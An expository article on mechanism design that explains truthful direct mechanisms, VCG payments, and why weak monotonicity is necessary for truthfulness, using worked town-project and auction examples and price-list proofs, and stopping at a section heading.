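# Weak monotonicity as a necessary condition for truthful mechanisms with several alternatives

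## What is a truthful mechanism, and what changes with more than two alternatives?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set the rules for a collective decision when the participants know things that the organiser does not. A town choosing one building project, or a seller with one painting and several interested buyers, would like to decide according to how much each person values the options. But only the people themselves know those values, and they may gain by misreporting them. The subject began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system of messages and a rule that turns every collection of messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility, under which honest reporting is the best strategy for each participant whatever the others do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory*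 (2007), written as background to that year's economics prize, traces this history.

Much of the theory since then has asked which decision rules an organiser can combine with payments so that nobody gains by lying. Every such rule must pass a test called weak monotonicity, which concerns only how the chosen alternative changes when one person changes their report. A simpler test is enough in some cases, and starting with those helps show why weak monotonicity is needed.

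### The model

A group of agents faces a finite set of alternatives, exactly one of which will occur. An alternative describes everything about the outcome except who pays what. Each agent has a valuation (also called a type), a private list of money values, one for each alternative. The organiser doesn't know an agent's valuation but does know the agent's domain, the set of valuations the agent might have. For a town choosing among three projects, the domain may contain every list of three numbers. In the sale of a single painting, the domain is much smaller because a bidder assigns the same value, zero, to every alternative in which someone else gets the painting.

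A choice rule is a function f that maps the agents' reported valuations to an alternative. A payment rule sets what each agent pays, based on all the reports. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* calls this pair a direct mechanism. It is "direct" because the agents only report their valuations.

The model also assumes quasi-linear utility, which is the value of the chosen alternative minus the payment. An agent who values the alternative at 6 and pays 2 ends up with 4. Economists call this assumption the absence of income effects, because someone willing to pay 6 for a park would still pay 6 after paying a large bill. This is reasonable for modest sums and less so for sums that would change how a person lives. The assumption puts values and payments on one scale, so a payment can exactly offset a difference in value.

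Payments are one way to avoid a limit on choice rules that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Suppose that agents can only rank the alternatives, that any ranking is possible, and that each of at least three alternatives wins for some set of rankings. Then the only choice rule safe from strategic misreporting is a dictatorship, in which one agent's favourite always wins.

A mechanism is truthful if no agent can ever do better by lying. Take an agent with valuation v, let u be any other valuation in the agent's domain, and write w for the reports of everyone else. Truthfulness requires

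v(f(v, w)) − p(v, w) ≥ v(f(u, w)) − p(u, w)

for every agent, every v and u, and every w. On the left is the agent's utility from honesty. On the right is the utility from reporting u, and the v in front of the bracket is easy to overlook: a lie changes the alternative and the payment, but the agent still enjoys the result according to the true valuation. Because the inequality must hold for every w, an honest agent needs no forecast of what the others will report. Ties are allowed, so a lie may do equally well but never better.

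A choice rule is implementable if at least one payment rule makes it part of a truthful mechanism. Nisan calls a truthful mechanism "incentive compatible". Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, call the mechanism "truth-telling" and use "truthful" for an implementable choice rule.

### Why direct mechanisms are enough

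Real institutions seldom ask people for a full list of values, as a direct mechanism does. They hold rounds of bidding or let people negotiate. By the revelation principle, a direct mechanism can achieve whatever any such procedure can, however elaborate. Gibbard stated a first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it later in the decade.

To prove this, suppose that each agent in some procedure has a dominant strategy, meaning a way of acting that is best whatever the others do, and let s(v) be the action an agent with valuation v takes under that strategy. In the direct mechanism, agents report valuations and the organiser carries out the corresponding actions for them. An agent with valuation v who reports u causes the action s(u) instead of s(v). If this made the agent better off, taking s(u) would also have done so in the original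 procedure, and s(v) would not have been the best action there. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism, and it leads to the same alternative and payments as the original procedure.

An ascending auction shows how an indirect mechanism can be turned into a direct one. The auctioneer raises the price, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the runner-up stopped. A bidder who knows their value for the item should stay in until the price reaches it. The direct version asks for the values at once, gives the item to the highest bidder and charges the second-highest bid. Nisan points out that indirect procedures can still require much less communication. But any choice rule that an indirect procedure implements in dominant strategies can also be implemented by a truthful direct mechanism, so a condition that all truthful direct mechanisms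 satisfy also applies to the choice rules of these indirect procedures.

### Ann, Ben and the library

Suppose that a town with two residents, Ann and Ben, will build a park, a library or a road. Their values, in thousands of dollars, are these:

| | Park | Library | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The choice rule maximises total reported value, so the library wins with 8.

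Without payments, people can gain under this rule by exaggerating. If Ann claims that the park is worth 9 to her, the park's total rises to 9 and she gets a project worth 6 to her instead of 3. Charging people what they say the winning project is worth to them gives them a reason to understate its value. If Ben truthfully reports that the library is worth 5 to him, he pays 5 and gains nothing. If he reports 4, the library still wins (3 + 4 = 7, against 6 for the park) and he gains 1.

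The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism removes both temptations. William Vickrey had the basic idea for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it for public projects in 1971 and 1973. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the result came as a surprise, since economists had generally believed that people would never reveal what a public good was worth to them. In the version with Clarke's payments, each agent pays the loss that their presence causes to everyone else:

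payment = (the most the others could have had without this agent) − (what the others get from the chosen alternative).

For Ann, "the others" means Ben. The town would build his favourite, the library, worth 5 to him, with or without her. He loses nothing because of her, so she pays 5 − 5 = 0. Without Ben, the town would build the park, worth 6 to Ann, instead of the library, worth 3 to her. Ben pays the value she loses, which is 6 − 3 = 3. Ann ends with a utility of 3 and Ben with 5 − 3 = 2.

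Ann's lie about the park no longer works. If she reports 9 and the park wins, Ben's value drops from 5 to 0, so she must pay 5 for a project worth 6 to her. That leaves her with 1, compared with 3 if she reports honestly. More generally, no agent can gain by lying. The "most the others could have had" does not depend on the agent's own report, so it is a constant for the agent. Apart from that constant, the agent's utility is their true value for the chosen alternative plus the others' reported values for it. The choice rule maximises this sum when the agent reports honestly, so no lie can increase it. The payments are not meant to cover the cost of building anything, and in general they will not.

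### Two alternatives: one number and a threshold

Without the road, the town chooses only between the park and the library. Ann still has two private numbers, 6 and 3, but apart from ties, only the difference between them can affect the outcome of a truthful mechanism.

Hold Ben's report fixed. In a truthful mechanism Ann's payment can depend on her own report only through the alternative it brings about. If two of her reports both led to the park but at different payments, she would always send the cheaper one. So Ann faces one price for the park and one for the library. She prefers the park when

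v(park) − v(library) > price of the park − price of the library,

and she prefers the library when the inequality runs the other way. The right-hand side is a threshold, which Ben's report may move and Ann's cannot. With total value as the choice rule and Ben reporting 0 and 5, Ann's threshold is 5. Her difference is 3, so the town builds the library. Ben gets the library if he values it above the park by more than 3; his difference is 5, and he pays the threshold, 3. If an agent's difference sits exactly on the threshold, the agent is indifferent and the rule may go either way. Marchant and Mishra, in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, prove a matching result for all agents together. In domains where values have no upper limit, if two sets of reports give every agent the same difference, an implementable rule treats the two sets alike.

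The converse also holds. If each agent faces a threshold of this kind under a choice rule, charging the agent the threshold for one alternative and nothing for the other makes the mechanism truthful. Such rules can have little to do with total value. Suppose the town builds the park whenever the cube of Ann's difference (park minus library) plus Ben's difference is at least zero. If Ann's difference is 3 and Ben's is −5, the sum is 27 − 5 = 22 and the town builds the park, although the library is worth more in total. Ann's threshold is the cube root of 5, about 1.71, and if she pays that for the park, she has no reason to lie. Ben has no reason to lie either, because he would have to pay 27 to switch the choice to the library, which is worth only 5 more to him. With two alternatives, then, a rule is implementable exactly when an increase in an agent's difference never switches the choice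 from the park to the library.

### The one-item auction

The sale of a single item has the same structure even with many bidders. If three people bid for a painting, there are three alternatives, one for each possible winner, but each bidder cares only about whether they win. In Vickrey's second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 9, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7, which is also the threshold their bid must exceed to win.

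Nisan treats such cases together as single-parameter domains. Each agent has a publicly known set of winning alternatives, values all of them at the same private number, and values the rest at zero. There can be many alternatives. When someone buys a route through a network, every possible path is an alternative, but the owner of one link cares only whether the path uses that link. In these domains a choice rule is implementable exactly when it is monotone in each agent's number, meaning that an agent who wins with some bid also wins with any higher bid if the other bids stay the same. Winners pay their threshold, which Nisan calls the critical value, and losers pay nothing.

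Truthfulness requires this. Suppose a bid of 5 wins at price p and a bid of 8 loses. A bidder whose true value is 5 must not gain by bidding 8 and losing, so 5 − p ≥ 0. A bidder whose true value is 8 must not gain by bidding 5 and winning, so 8 − p ≤ 0. No price is both at most 5 and at least 8, so the rule can't be truthful.

Monotonicity of this kind entered auction theory through Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, which asks how a seller with one object can earn the most from bidders whose values are uncertain. Myerson's condition is somewhat different. It concerns a bidder's probability of winning, averaged over what the other bidders' values might be, and it requires honesty to be best on average when the others are honest too. Write Q(t) for this probability when the bidder's value is t, and U(t) for the bidder's expected utility. A bidder with value t who pretends to have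 the lower value s gets what a bidder with value s would get, plus the extra t − s whenever the pretence wins the object. Honesty must be at least as good as that, and the same must hold with the two values exchanged. Together the two requirements give

(t − s) Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s) Q(t),

and since t is larger than s, Q(t) cannot be smaller than Q(s). Myerson also proved the converse: if the probability of winning never falls as the value rises, suitable payments make honesty an equilibrium. The condition compares a bidder only with the same bidder at another value. It does not require the highest bidder to win, and in some of Myerson's revenue-maximising auctions the highest bidder loses.

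### Three alternatives

In both the two-project town and the auction, raising a bid never turns a win into a loss. This condition is well defined because each agent's report reduces to one number, so any two reports can be ranked. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that Myerson's condition applies only where a single real number determines an agent's type. It does not cover an auction of several different objects. If a lamp and a table are for sale, a bidder has separate values for the lamp, the table and the pair. If the bidder raises the bid for the lamp and lowers the bid for the pair, the new bid is neither higher nor lower overall than the old one.

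When the road is back on the town's list, Ann's valuation has two independent differences, such as park minus library and road minus library. If Ben's report stays the same, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments amount to prices for Ann of 5 for the park, 0 for the library and 1 for the road. There are now three boundaries in a plane, rather than one threshold on a line. The park beats the library if Ann values it over 5 more than the library, the road beats the library if she values it over 1 more, and the park beats the road if she values it over 4 more than the road. A change in her valuation can cross one boundary while moving away from another.

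Suppose that Ann's values for the park, the library and the road change from 6, 3 and 0 to 6, 5 and 7. Her value for the library has risen, both in itself and relative to the park, which now leads it by 1 instead of 3. Yet the town switches from the library to the road, because the totals are now 6 for the park, 10 for the library and 11 for the road. Ann also prefers the road at her prices, since her value minus her payment would be 6 for the road and 5 for the library. A truthful mechanism can therefore drop an alternative after someone raises her bid for it.

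The slogan "a higher bid never loses" could be restricted to changes in which one alternative gains on all the others, but most changes among three or more alternatives are mixed. In Ann's change, for example, the library gained on the park and fell behind the road, so the restricted slogan would not apply. Looking at payments does not solve the problem either, because someone who proposes a new choice rule may not know whether any suitable payments exist. We therefore need a condition on the choice rule alone that can replace the slogan when valuations have no order from low to high.

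## What does weak monotonicity require of a choice rule?

Weak monotonicity requires that if a change in an agent's report changes the rule's choice, the agent's value for the new alternative must have risen at least as much as the agent's value for the old one. This comparison can be made for any two valuations, whether or not one is higher overall.

### The condition and its two forms

Take one agent and hold w, the reports of everyone else, fixed. Suppose that the rule chooses a when the agent reports v and b when the agent reports u, so that f(v, w) = a and f(u, w) = b. Weak monotonicity requires

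u(b) − v(b) ≥ u(a) − v(a).

On the left is the gain in value of the new alternative, and on the right is the gain of the old one. Either gain can be negative. Adding v(b) to both sides and subtracting u(a) gives a second form:

u(b) − u(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

Each side is now the player's value for b minus their value for a, under the new valuation on the left and the old valuation on the right. The two forms are equivalent, but the first is convenient for checking examples by hand and the second for drawing pictures. Nisan describes the condition as requiring that, if a change in one player's report changes the choice, the new alternative must have become more valuable to that player relative to the old one. This is slightly too strong, because the inequality also holds when the relative value stays the same.

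A choice rule as a whole is weakly monotone if the inequality holds for every agent, for every pair of valuations in that agent's domain and for every w. For agent i, with valuations vᵢ and uᵢ, the full condition is

uᵢ(f(uᵢ, w)) − uᵢ(f(vᵢ, w)) ≥ vᵢ(f(uᵢ, w)) − vᵢ(f(vᵢ, w)).

If both reports lead to the same alternative, both sides are zero, so the condition holds. Nisan calls the condition local because it applies to each agent and each w separately. He regards this as a drawback because the definition gives little idea of what the weakly monotone rules look like as a group.

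### Some changes in Ann's report

Ann values the park, the library and the road at 6, 3 and 0, while Ben values them at 0, 5 and 4. The town chooses the option with the highest total value, so it builds the library. If Ann's values become 10, 4 and 0, the totals are 10 for the park, 9 for the library and 4 for the road, so the town chooses the park instead. Ann's value has risen by 4 for the park and by 1 for the library, and the condition holds because 4 ≥ 1. In the second form, the park's lead over the library in Ann's values has grown from 3 to 6.

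The condition also holds in the example that disproved the slogan "a higher bid never loses". When Ann's values for the park, library and road went from 6, 3 and 0 to 6, 5 and 7, the town dropped the library although she had raised her bid for it. But her value for the library rose by only 2, while her value for the road rose by 7. An alternative can even win after an agent lowers the bid for it. If Ann's values fall to 5.5, 0 and 0, the totals are 5.5, 5 and 4, and the park replaces the library. This change satisfies the condition because her value for the park fell by only 0.5, while her value for the library fell by 3.

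Suppose instead that the town uses a rule that picks the library when Ann reports 6, 3 and 0, but the park when she reports 6, 5 and 0, with Ben's report unchanged. Ann's value for the library has risen by 2 and her value for the park has stayed the same, yet the choice has moved from the library to the park. Weak monotonicity allows that switch only if her value for the park rises by at least as much as her value for the library, so the rule violates it. One such pair of reports is enough for a violation, whatever the rule picks for other reports.

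Maximising total value never produces a switch like this. To prove it, write S(x) for the sum of the other agents' reported values for alternative x. Since the rule chooses a at v and b at u,

v(a) + S(a) ≥ v(b) + S(b) and

u(b) + S(b) ≥ u(a) + S(a).

When we add the two inequalities, S(a) and S(b) appear on both sides and cancel. This leaves v(a) + u(b) ≥ v(b) + u(a), or equivalently u(b) − v(b) ≥ u(a) − v(a).

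The proof does not depend on S being a sum of values. Any number attached to each alternative would cancel in the same way, provided that the agent's own report cannot change it. A town that adds a bonus of 2 to the park before comparing totals therefore has a weakly monotone rule too. A weakly monotone rule can still make poor decisions. For example, a town could always build Ann's favourite project. This rule is weakly monotone because S is zero everywhere for Ann, and Ben's report never changes the outcome.

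### Several units of the same good

In an auction of identical units, it is easier to describe a bidder by marginal values: v₁ for the first unit, v₂ for the second, and so on. The value of n units is the sum of the first n marginal values. Suppose that a bidder gets m units when reporting v and a larger number n when reporting u. The values of the first m units cancel out of the difference form, and what remains is

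uₘ₊₁ + … + uₙ ≥ vₘ₊₁ + … + vₙ.

If a bidder's new report wins it extra units, their total value must be at least as high under the new report as under the old one. With a single unit, that total has one term, and the condition is the familiar one that raising a winning bid never makes it lose.

Under weak monotonicity, one observed choice can determine the choice at many other reports. Suppose that two units are for sale and a bidder who reports marginal values of 5 and 3 gets nothing. If the bidder instead reports 4 and 3.5, the bidder must again get nothing, even though the second marginal value is higher. Getting one unit would require a first marginal value of at least 5, and getting two would require a total of at least 8, but the new report gives only 4 and 7.5. *Incentive Compatibility in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen, 2003) also shows that if a bidder who gets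 k units raises the marginal value of the kth unit, lowers that of the next one and leaves the rest unchanged, the bidder still gets exactly k.

Weak monotonicity is stronger than the requirement that a bidder who raises every marginal value never gets fewer units. *Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) gives an example. Three units are for sale, and each marginal value lies between 0 and 1. The bidder gets nothing if the first and third marginal values are both zero, and all three units otherwise. A bidder who raises every marginal value ends up with a positive first one and gets all three units, so the rule meets the simpler requirement. But a bidder with marginal values of 0, 1 and 0 gets nothing, while one with 0.01, 0 and 0 gets all three units. This violates weak monotonicity because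 the three units are worth 1 to the first bidder and only 0.01 to the second.

### The geometry

With the others' reports again held fixed, the agent's valuations fall into groups according to the alternative that the rule chooses. By the difference form, v(b) − v(a) is at least as large at every valuation in b's group as at any valuation in a's group. There must therefore be a number c such that v(b) − v(a) is at most c throughout a's group and at least c throughout b's. The valuations at which v(b) − v(a) equals c form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. The two groups lie on opposite sides of this hyperplane, though either may include points on it.

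Conversely, if every pair of alternatives has such a number c, then u(b) − u(a) ≥ c ≥ v(b) − v(a) whenever changing the agent's report from v to u moves the choice from a to b. The rule is therefore weakly monotone for this agent and these reports of the others. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen note that the separation does not depend on the shape of the domain, so it holds even if the domain has gaps.

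Because only differences in value matter, a valuation of three alternatives can be plotted as a point in the plane. Crowell and Tran (2016), in *Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design*, subtract the value of the first outcome from the other two, which turns the valuation (1, 1.5, 2) into the point (0.5, 1). For Ann, we can subtract the value of the library. The horizontal axis then shows how much more she values the park than the library, and the vertical axis shows how much more she values the road than the library. Her original valuation is the point (3, −3).

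When Ben's report is fixed and the rule maximizes total value, Ann's three boundaries become a vertical line at 5, a horizontal line at 1 and a sloping line between the park's and road's regions. They meet at (5, 1), with the library's region to the lower left, the park's to the right and the road's above. Ann's change to 10, 4 and 0 moves her to (6, −4), across the vertical line and into the park's region. Her change to 6, 5 and 7 moves her to (1, 2), in the road's region. The rule that violated the condition chose the library at (3, −3) and the park at (1, −5). No vertical boundary could have the library's point on its left and the park's point on its right, because the park's point is further left.

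Weak monotonicity thus fixes the direction of each boundary but not its position, which depends on the rule. *The Polyhedral Geometry of Truthful Auctions* (Joswig, Klimm and Spitz, 2022) studies the resulting layouts for bidders whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items in it. With two items, a bidder's valuation is a point in a plane. Any boundary between winning both items and winning nothing lies on a line where the sum of the two values is constant, and any boundary between winning only one item and winning only the other lies on a line where their difference is constant.

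In their simplest example, a rival has bid 1 for each item and each item goes to the higher bidder. The four regions meet at the point (1, 1), so a bidder who values each item at just under 1 wins nothing, and one who values each at just over 1 wins both. In any other layout, one of two possible sloping boundaries separates two of the regions and keeps the other two from touching. Angelina Vidali had shown earlier that these are the only layouts possible for truthful mechanisms with two items. Joswig and colleagues find 23 layouts for three items and 3,706,261 for four, leaving aside special cases like the four-way meeting point and counting layouts that differ only by swapping items as one.

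Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, write the condition as a product of two changes. Each choice is a list with a 1 for the chosen alternative and a 0 for each of the others, so a move from the library to the park changes the list by (1, −1, 0). When Ann's values rise from 6, 3 and 0 to 10, 4 and 0, her valuation changes by (4, 1, 0). Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding the results gives 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. Weak monotonicity requires that this sum is never negative. In the violation, her valuation changed by (0, 2, 0), so the sum is −2. If the choice and the valuation were both single numbers, the same requirement would define a non-decreasing function, which is why "monotonicity" is a reasonable name.

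### Ties and joint changes

Weak monotonicity does not determine which project the town chooses on a boundary, where two projects tie. If Ann reports 8, 3 and 0, the park and the library tie with totals of 8. If she reports 9, 4 and 0, they tie with totals of 9. The town may build the park in one case and the library in the other, because Ann's values for both differ by 1 between the reports and the condition allows equal changes. The proof for total value used only inequalities that allow equality, so it holds however the town breaks ties.

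The condition also places no direct restriction on what happens when several agents change their reports at once. In an example from the supplement by Bikhchandani and colleagues, two people both lose a broadband connection when both value it more. Ann and Ben can each get a connection, and neither cares whether the other has one. Each gets connected if their own value exceeds twice the other's value minus 10, and pays that threshold. The mechanism is truthful because nobody can influence their own threshold. If both value a connection at 9, both thresholds are 8 and both get connected. If both value it at 11, both thresholds are 12 and neither gets connected.

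Weak monotonicity still holds at each step. If Ann alone moves from 9 to 11, she keeps her connection and Ben loses his, because his threshold rises to 12. Ann's value for both the old and the new alternative rises by 2. If Ben then moves from 9 to 11, he remains unconnected and Ann loses her connection. Ben's value for both alternatives stays at zero. This truthful mechanism would violate a version of the condition that applied to joint changes and required at least one agent's value for the new alternative to rise as much as for the old.

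### Testing a rule pair by pair

When the domain is finite, one can test a rule for weak monotonicity by checking each pair of valuations. Suppose Ann has four possible valuations and Ben's report is fixed. The rule maximises total value except when Ann's values are 6, 5 and 0, where it picks the park.

| Change in Ann's values | Choice | Gain of new alternative | Gain of old alternative | Condition |
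|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 → 10, 4, 0 | library → park | 4 | 1 | holds |
| 6, 3, 0 → 6, 5, 7 | library → road | 7 | 2 | holds |
| 6, 3, 0 → 6, 5, 0 | library → park | 0 | 2 | fails |
| 10, 4, 0 → 6, 5, 7 | park → road | 7 | −4 | holds |
| 10, 4, 0 → 6, 5, 0 | park → park | – | – | holds |
| 6, 5, 7 → 6, 5, 0 | road → park | 0 | −7 | holds |

Each pair needs only one check, because reversing the change gives the same inequality. A full test repeats the table for every report Ben might make, then checks Ben's valuations the same way. If Ben also has four possible valuations, there are 6 × 4 = 24 checks for each resident and 48 in all.

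A shortcut for longer lists uses a quantity from the proofs of Bikhchandani and colleagues. It adds the library's smallest lead over the park, among reports for which the rule chooses the library, to the park's smallest lead over the library, among reports for which the rule chooses the park. The condition holds for these two alternatives exactly when the sum is at least zero. In the table, the library's lead is 3 − 6 = −3 and the park's smallest lead is 6 − 5 = 1, so the sum is −2 and the rule fails. With a thousand valuations and three alternatives, the shortcut takes 2,000 subtractions and three sums instead of 499,500 pairwise checks.

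A rule must pass this test to be weakly monotone, but a rule that passes may still have no payments that make it truthful. This is because the condition that Jean-Charles Rochet proved necessary and sufficient in 1987 covers cycles of any length as well as pairs.

### Where the condition came from

Two groups arrived at weak monotonicity in 2003. In *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions*, the computer scientists Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan (2003) studied auctions in which people bid on bundles of different goods. They wanted to know how far Kevin Roberts's 1979 theorem about unrestricted valuations extends to these auctions. The economists Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen studied auctions of identical units and called their condition "non-decreasing in marginal utilities". They learned of the other paper after finishing their own, and wrote that Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan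 had reached a similar result independently. The two groups then wrote a combined paper, published in *Econometrica* in July 2006, which called the condition weak monotonicity.

The inequality is the two-valuation case of Rochet's condition. The new finding was that this case alone is enough in many settings.

Researchers have since used weak monotonicity to study how to assign tasks to machines when only a machine's owner knows how long it would take on each task. Nisan and Amir Ronen conjectured that with n machines, no truthful mechanism can guarantee finishing in less than n times the shortest possible time. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) relies on the fact that if the reports about some tasks stay fixed, the allocation of the remaining tasks is still weakly monotone. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026) instead uses the shape of the region of reported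 times at which one machine gets every task in a group. The region has flat sides, and each side is an upper limit on the total time for some of those tasks.

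## Why must every truthful mechanism satisfy weak monotonicity?

If a choice rule moves from a to b when an agent's report changes from v to u, an agent with valuation v could lie by reporting u to get b, and an agent with valuation u could lie by reporting v to get a. Payments that discourage one lie make the other more attractive. A truthful mechanism must prevent both with the same payments, and it can do so only if the value of b minus the value of a is at least as large under u as under v.

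There are several ways to turn this into a proof. The shortest compares the two lies directly. Another shows that each agent in a truthful mechanism in effect chooses from a price list, and a third looks at how an honest agent's utility changes with the agent's valuation. All of them hold the other agents' reports, w, fixed, with f(v, w) = a and f(u, w) = b.

### Two constraints and one payment difference

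The proof that Bikhchandani and colleagues give needs only the definition of truthfulness. Write p(v, w) and p(u, w) for the agent's payments after the two reports. An agent with valuation v must not gain by reporting u, so

v(a) − p(v, w) ≥ v(b) − p(u, w).

An agent with valuation u must not gain by reporting v, so

u(b) − p(u, w) ≥ u(a) − p(v, w).

Both inequalities limit the same quantity, the extra payment p(u, w) − p(v, w) that comes with reporting u. By the first, the extra payment must be at least v(b) − v(a), or an agent with valuation v would find b worth the money. By the second, it can be at most u(b) − u(a), or an agent with valuation u would rather settle for a. Therefore

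u(b) − u(a) ≥ p(u, w) − p(v, w) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

The payment difference lies between two value differences. If we drop it from the middle, what remains is weak monotonicity in its difference form.

Either constraint alone would be easy to satisfy. To stop an agent with valuation v from reporting u, the organiser could charge a very large amount for the report u. But the organiser can't tell a false report of u from a true one, so an agent whose valuation is u would face the same charge and would report v to avoid it.

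Consider again the rule that picks the library when Ann reports 6, 3 and 0 for the park, the library and the road, but the park when she reports 6, 5 and 0. Suppose the town charges her 2 more for the park than for the library. If her true values are 6, 3 and 0, the library is worth 3 to her and the park is worth 6 − 2 = 4, so she gains 1 by lying. If her true values are 6, 5 and 0, honesty brings her the park and a utility of 4, while a lie brings her the library and a utility of 5. She gains 1 by lying here too. Other charges only move the problem around:

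| Extra charge for the park | Gain from lying at 6, 3, 0 | Gain from lying at 6, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 |

The two gains always add up to 2. For any rule, the gain from reporting u when the truth is v, plus the gain from reporting v when the truth is u, equals

[v(b) − v(a)] − [u(b) − u(a)],

and no payment appears in this expression. Weak monotonicity requires that it is never positive. When it is positive, at least one of the two lies must gain the agent half of it or more, whatever the organiser charges. The size of a violation therefore matters in practice. If Ann would lie only for a gain of more than 1, an extra charge of 2 would keep her honest under this rule, although the mechanism would not be truthful in the strict sense.

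Ashlagi and colleagues add the two constraints, which cancels the payments and gives the condition as a product of two changes. This is quicker, but it discards the payment difference, which is useful.

### A price list for each agent

The two-constraint proof treats p(v, w) and p(u, w) as unrelated numbers, but the payments in a truthful mechanism have more structure. With any number of alternatives, as in the town with two projects, the agent faces one price for each alternative. These prices may depend on the others' reports but not on the agent's own. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan used this fact to prove weak monotonicity in 2003, and Nisan does the same in the textbook chapter.

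As with two projects, each alternative a has a single price, P(a). If two reports led to a at different payments, an agent whose true valuation matched the more expensive report would send the cheaper one.

Next, the rule must pick an alternative that is best for the agent at these prices. Suppose an agent with valuation v gets a, but v(b) − P(b) is larger than v(a) − P(a) for some alternative b that the agent could have obtained by reporting u. Reporting u would give the agent b at the price P(b) and leave it better off than reporting v, so again the mechanism would not be truthful.

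Nisan also proves the converse. If each agent faces a price list that depends only on the others' reports, and the rule always picks an alternative that is best for each agent at those prices, the mechanism is truthful. An agent who lies can only change which alternative on the list is chosen, and telling the truth already gets the agent the best one.

An agent may be unable to obtain some alternatives, whatever she reports. If Ann never values anything above 10 and Ben reports 0, 50 and 4, she cannot make the town build the park. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) covers such cases by allowing infinite prices on the list.

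Economists call this result the taxation principle. An income tax works in a similar way. The government publishes the tax due at each income and lets people decide how much to earn, without asking them how productive they are. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the principle to at least Hammond's work in 1979, and its name to Guesnerie's in 1981.

In the town, Ben's report of 0, 5 and 4 gives Ann a price of 5 for the park, 0 for the library and 1 for the road. Subtracting these prices from her values gives her utility from each project:

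| Ann's values | Park at 5 | Library at 0 | Road at 1 | The town builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | library |
| 10, 4, 0 | 5 | 4 | −1 | park |
| 6, 5, 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 | road |
| 5.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | park |

Each time, the project with the highest total value is also the one that Ann would buy at her prices.

Weak monotonicity now follows from comparing two choices from one list. When Ann's values are 6, 3 and 0, she gets the library although the park was available for 5 more. The park's lead over the library in her values, which is 3, must therefore be at most 5. When her values are 10, 4 and 0, she gets the park although the library was available for 5 less, so the park's lead, which is now 6, must be at least 5. Because the price gap is 5 both times, the lead cannot have fallen. In symbols,

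v(b) − v(a) ≤ P(b) − P(a) ≤ u(b) − u(a).

These are the same inequalities as in the two-constraint proof, but the middle term is now a fixed number for each pair of alternatives, whichever reports lead to them. It is also the number c that separates the two groups of valuations in the geometric version of the condition. The boundary between the library's region and the park's region lies where Ann values the park 5 more than the library, because the park costs her 5 more.

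No price list exists for the rule that picks the library when the park is worth 6, the library 3 and the third alternative 0, but picks the park when the library's value rises to 5. The first choice requires the park to cost at least 3 more than the library, and the second requires it to cost at most 1 more.

A rule that satisfies the condition may leave some freedom in the prices. *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (2020) uses limits on the price gap between every two alternatives that the agent can bring about. If 6, 3, 0 and 10, 4, 0 were Ann's only possible valuations, any gap from 3 to 6 between the park and the library would give her no reason to lie. If she can have any values, the town builds the library in some cases where she values the park at just under 5 more than the library, and the park in some cases where she values it at just over 5 more, so the gap must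 be exactly 5.

The price differences on a price list must also be consistent with each other. The road costs Ann 4 less than the park and the park costs her 5 more than the library, so the road must cost her 1 more than the library. Weak monotonicity constrains each pair of alternatives separately and does not include this requirement, which is why longer cycles of valuations matter for whether payments exist.

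Economists have long used this reasoning in revealed-preference theory, where someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they like it at least as much. They usually study how a consumer with fixed tastes responds to price changes, whereas Ann's tastes change while prices stay fixed. With quasi-linear utility, though, a rise of 4 in her value for the park affects her choice exactly as a price cut of 4 would. Weak monotonicity is then a version of the law of demand in which a buyer switches from a to b only if the price of b has fallen by at least as much as the price of a.

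The price list also explains why weak monotonicity requires the others' reports to stay fixed. When Ann reports 6, 3 and 0, Ben's prices for the park, the library and the road are 0, 3 and 6. When she reports 10, 4 and 0, they are 0, 6 and 10. If Ben's value for the library rises from 5 to 5.5 at the same time and his other values stay the same, he loses the library even though he now values it more, because its price to him has doubled. His two choices come from different price lists, so comparing them does not give a condition on his values alone.

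If we know what a truthful mechanism does at one report, we can use prices to work out what it must do at another. Suppose a mechanism pays the owners of machines to perform tasks, and an owner's cost for a set of tasks is the total time they take. One owner then reports less time for every task the machine has and more time for every task it doesn't have. Any other set of tasks either lacks a task whose reported time fell or includes one whose reported time rose. If the payments are unchanged, the current set has improved relative to every other set, so the machine must keep exactly the tasks it has.

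*A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* describes consequences of this kind as a standard tool for proving limits on what truthful mechanisms can achieve. Such proofs require only that weak monotonicity be necessary for truthfulness. If every weakly monotone rule performs badly, so does every truthful mechanism, even if some weakly monotone rules have no payments that make them truthful.

Computer scientists also use price lists to study how much information the participants in a mechanism must exchange. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* defines the "taxation complexity" of a mechanism as the number of bits needed to identify which of the possible lists an agent faces. This measure could not have come from the two-constraint proof, which involves only two payments at a time.

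### The honest agent's utility is convex

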